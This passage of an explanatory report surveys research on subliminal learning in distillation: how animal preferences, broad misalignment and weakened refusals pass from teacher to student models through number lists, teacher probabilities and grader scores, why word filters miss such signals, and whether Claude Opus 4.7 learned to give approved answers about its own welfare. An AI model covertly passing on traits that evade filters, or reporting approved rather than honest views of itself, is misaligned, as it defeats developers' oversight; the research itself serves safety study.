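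| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass to a student that doesn't share the teacher's starting weights, but the transfer is far weaker. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to also make the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

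The gap is similar with larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was prompted to love cats and wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

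Skills can pass in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters and then answered general chat prompts. Training on those answers improved letter counting in a student with the same base model, by 16.8 points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

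One explanation for this pattern is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, and the student learns to shift its own activations the same way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that these directions partly transferred between two OLMo models descended from the same base, helping each predict text written under a trait, but did not transfer between models from different families. The directions helped less on number sequences than on ordinary text.

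Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing on positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin through normal-looking text. Tang and colleagues point out that prose can carry a much wider range of meaning than numbers. Two unrelated models may both have learned from human writing which words tend to accompany approval, so some of this transfer could be ordinary learning from subtle cues in the word choice.

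### Conditions for transfer and the limits of filtering

Subliminal learning is sensitive to details that seem unimportant. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with its standard opening instruction, which begins "You are Qwen", up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favorite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.9%. Transfer also depended on the rank of the LoRA addition, which limits how many independent directions the added weights can change. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, and the best rank differed between animals.

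Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all of the weights, and concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. That conclusion looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. But the effect's sensitivity to how the student is trained is good reason not to treat one measured rate as typical, or one negative test as proof that a student is free of a trait.

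A filter that looks for words can't catch a signal carried by how often numbers appear. To test how much of the signal these frequencies carry, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier work with GPT-4.1 nano found that shuffling the teacher's numbers sharply reduced transfer, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

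More precise filters work better when the developer knows what to look for. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which ignoring the tokens where the two models' predictions diverged removed the effect. In ordinary distillation, ignoring those tokens would also discard much of what the student has to learn.

### Misalignment through the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation removes the teacher's text, but it doesn't prevent the teacher's traits from transferring. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on harmful advice or critiques in medicine or sports. Such narrow training often makes a model misaligned much more broadly. The students, copies of the model from before this training, learned from the teachers on harmless prompts. When the teachers wrote the answers, another model removed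 any that looked misaligned.

The table shows how often 8-billion-parameter Llama students later gave coherent but misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7% before training and averaged 83.3% for the teachers. The paper gives two averages for logit distillation on mathematics.

| Training | Prompts on many topics | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Logit distillation on the teacher's answers | 71.5% | 28–32% |
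| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On the broad prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did. The researchers tested whether this might be because the student was merely repeating its own rare bad answers, which the teacher had scored well. They removed misaligned answers from a Qwen student's training text before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of the text, and the final rate of misalignment did not change.

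A further experiment separated the effect of the teacher's probabilities from that of the text. The researchers used two Qwen models, one misaligned through bad medical tutoring and the other through bad sports summaries, and trained students to match one model's probabilities on text written by either. Students of the medical teacher averaged 52.8% misaligned answers when trained on its own text and 51.7% on the sports model's. Students of the sports teacher averaged 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical model's. The rates depended far more on which model supplied the probabilities than on which one wrote the text. The kind of text still affected how much misalignment passed to the student, as the lower rates for mathematics show.

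This harm comes from matching itself, and having the student write the text does not protect against it. Matching can also repair a student. When Askin and colleagues had misaligned students match an aligned teacher on harmless prompts, misalignment fell close to its original level under all three methods.

Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation also passes preferences between different models if their vocabularies are compatible. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 such pairs. The signal was partly explicit, because the student was still trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal names even though the text never mentioned animals. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same model but did not eliminate it. A developer who knows which trait to look for could use this exclusion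 as a partial remedy.

### Traits in a grader's scores

A grader easily passes on its preferences about the answers it grades. For example, students learned to praise themselves from a judge that rewarded self-praise. It is less obvious how a grader could pass on a trait unrelated to anything it grades. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether this happens with two small students, one Llama model and one Qwen model.

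The student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, biased toward one animal by a prompt or by fine-tuning. It scored each list, and the student trained on the scores with GRPO. A second student started from the same weights and trained under a judge biased toward a different animal. After 80 steps, the researchers compared how much each student's preference between the two animals had changed. They ran 48 combinations of student, animal pair, type of list and source of bias, and excluded two for technical reasons. They found reliable transfer of the judge's bias in 17 of the remaining 46, at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

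The effects were very small, typically changing the relative probability of the two names by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave them equal probability, the other would favor the judge's animal by about 52 to 48. In several of the 17 combinations, the animal that students actually named did not measurably change.

To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference $B$ for an animal in proportion to

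$$\sum_i A_i k_i$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of list $i$ and $k_i$ is how much more likely that list becomes when the student's weights move toward the preference. The trait passes only if the judge tends to favor lists with a high $k_i$. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal was associated with a bias toward larger or smaller numbers. The number bias mostly survived when the prompt said that the judge hated the animal, so much of what passed was an association with the word rather than an opinion about it.

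Judges from the other model family also scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favored different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges. This fits the evidence from output matching, where a shared base model usually makes transfer much stronger.

The experiment differs slightly from ordinary grading because each score was the log-probability that the judge gave to the list, which is close to the signal in on-policy distillation. A normal judge writes a verdict, which carries less information. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested a judge that chose between two answers in writing. When the judge's bias came only from its prompt, it had no significant effect on the student. A bias acquired through training had more effect, although these results are preliminary.

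Preferences can pass on a trait much more effectively when someone selects them for that purpose. One method measures how a biasing prompt changes a model's preference between two existing answers, and keeps the pairs for which the change best fits the bias. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs selected this way made students more sycophantic or misaligned, even though the pairs seemed unrelated to either trait. This happened with a student from the same model and with four unrelated ones. The biased model wrote none of the text, so having another model write the training data is not a reliable safeguard when an untrustworthy model selects it. But the method deliberately searches a large data set, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary grading would have the same effect by accident.

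Kim and Choi also report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed undesirable traits on to students in some settings. It is still unclear whether this happens in the case that matters most in practice, where a large judge from another company writes ordinary verdicts throughout a full RL run. A study of that case would need to test for hidden traits as well as for preference leakage, which inflates a student's score without necessarily changing the student.

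### Skills without safeguards

In the opposite failure, the student gains the teacher's skills but not its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that unauthorised distillation could cause this. Some safeguards are separate programs that block requests or answers, and copying the model's text doesn't copy them. Refusals come from the model itself, but a developer who collects only answers to coding problems will collect few refusals for the student to learn from.

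The best controlled measurements come from Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's refusals by suppressing an internal direction associated with refusing, at several strengths, and had each resulting teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained students that shared the teacher's base model on those answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

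| Suppression | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

At the strongest setting, the Qwen student's rate rose 54 points above its control's and the teacher's rose 88 points, so 61% of the damage passed to the student. Little of the damage passed to the Llama student until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. With only 100 requests, each rate could be off by up to about 10 points. Konig and colleagues also did not check whether randomly disrupting the teacher would do similar damage.

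In the first row, students of unmodified teachers complied with only one or two more requests than their teachers did, so training on harmless answers from a sound teacher did not remove these students' refusals. However, these students were already assistants trained to refuse some requests. A base model refuses few requests to begin with. If it comes from a different family than the teacher, it is also unlikely to learn to refuse from harmless text, because subliminal transfer between families is weak for good traits as well as bad ones.

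Such a student can still learn safe behavior from text that shows it. De la Fuente and Conmy's Qwen student took far fewer harmful actions after training on Claude's answers. Whether safeguards pass to the student therefore depends largely on which of the teacher's answers the developer collects. There is less evidence on honesty. Several distilled models lost factual accuracy, but that doesn't show whether they also lost their teacher's tendency to admit ignorance.

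In an internal study it described in November 2026, OpenAI measured how well risky skills transfer. Starting from the same pretrained model, it trained one student on the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, all of which users normally see, and another on the teacher's exact reasoning. The training tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

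After SFT, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports. After RL, it did better only when both students could use the most computation tested for their answers. With less computation, the student trained on visible output did better. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results support a modest version of that claim, because much of the advantage disappeared after RL. The tests measured only skill, so they don't show whether either student was more willing than the teacher to misuse it.

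### A model's character

A looser conjecture is that training a model to imitate a larger one can distort its character, for example by teaching it to state attitudes that don't fit the rest of its behavior. People have suggested this informally, and Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates how hard it is to test.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 rated its own circumstances at 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier model did. Part of the increase came from the model giving less weight to its own welfare and turning questions about it toward users and safety. Anthropic said it could not tell whether this was healthy equanimity or a trained habit of setting aside the model's own interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, suspects that the model learned to give approved answers about itself, probably from the combined effect of many training decisions. He stresses that he doesn't know what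 happened and that, as far as he can tell, nobody else does.

Neither account establishes that distillation was the cause. Training on answers about welfare, or rewards for sounding content, could produce the same pattern. The experiments on subliminal learning make it plausible that a model could absorb attitudes from a closely related model, but they mostly measured favorite animals and harmful advice, which are much simpler than character. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with the larger model's answers and the other with its own, then compare how consistently each copy describes itself across many settings.
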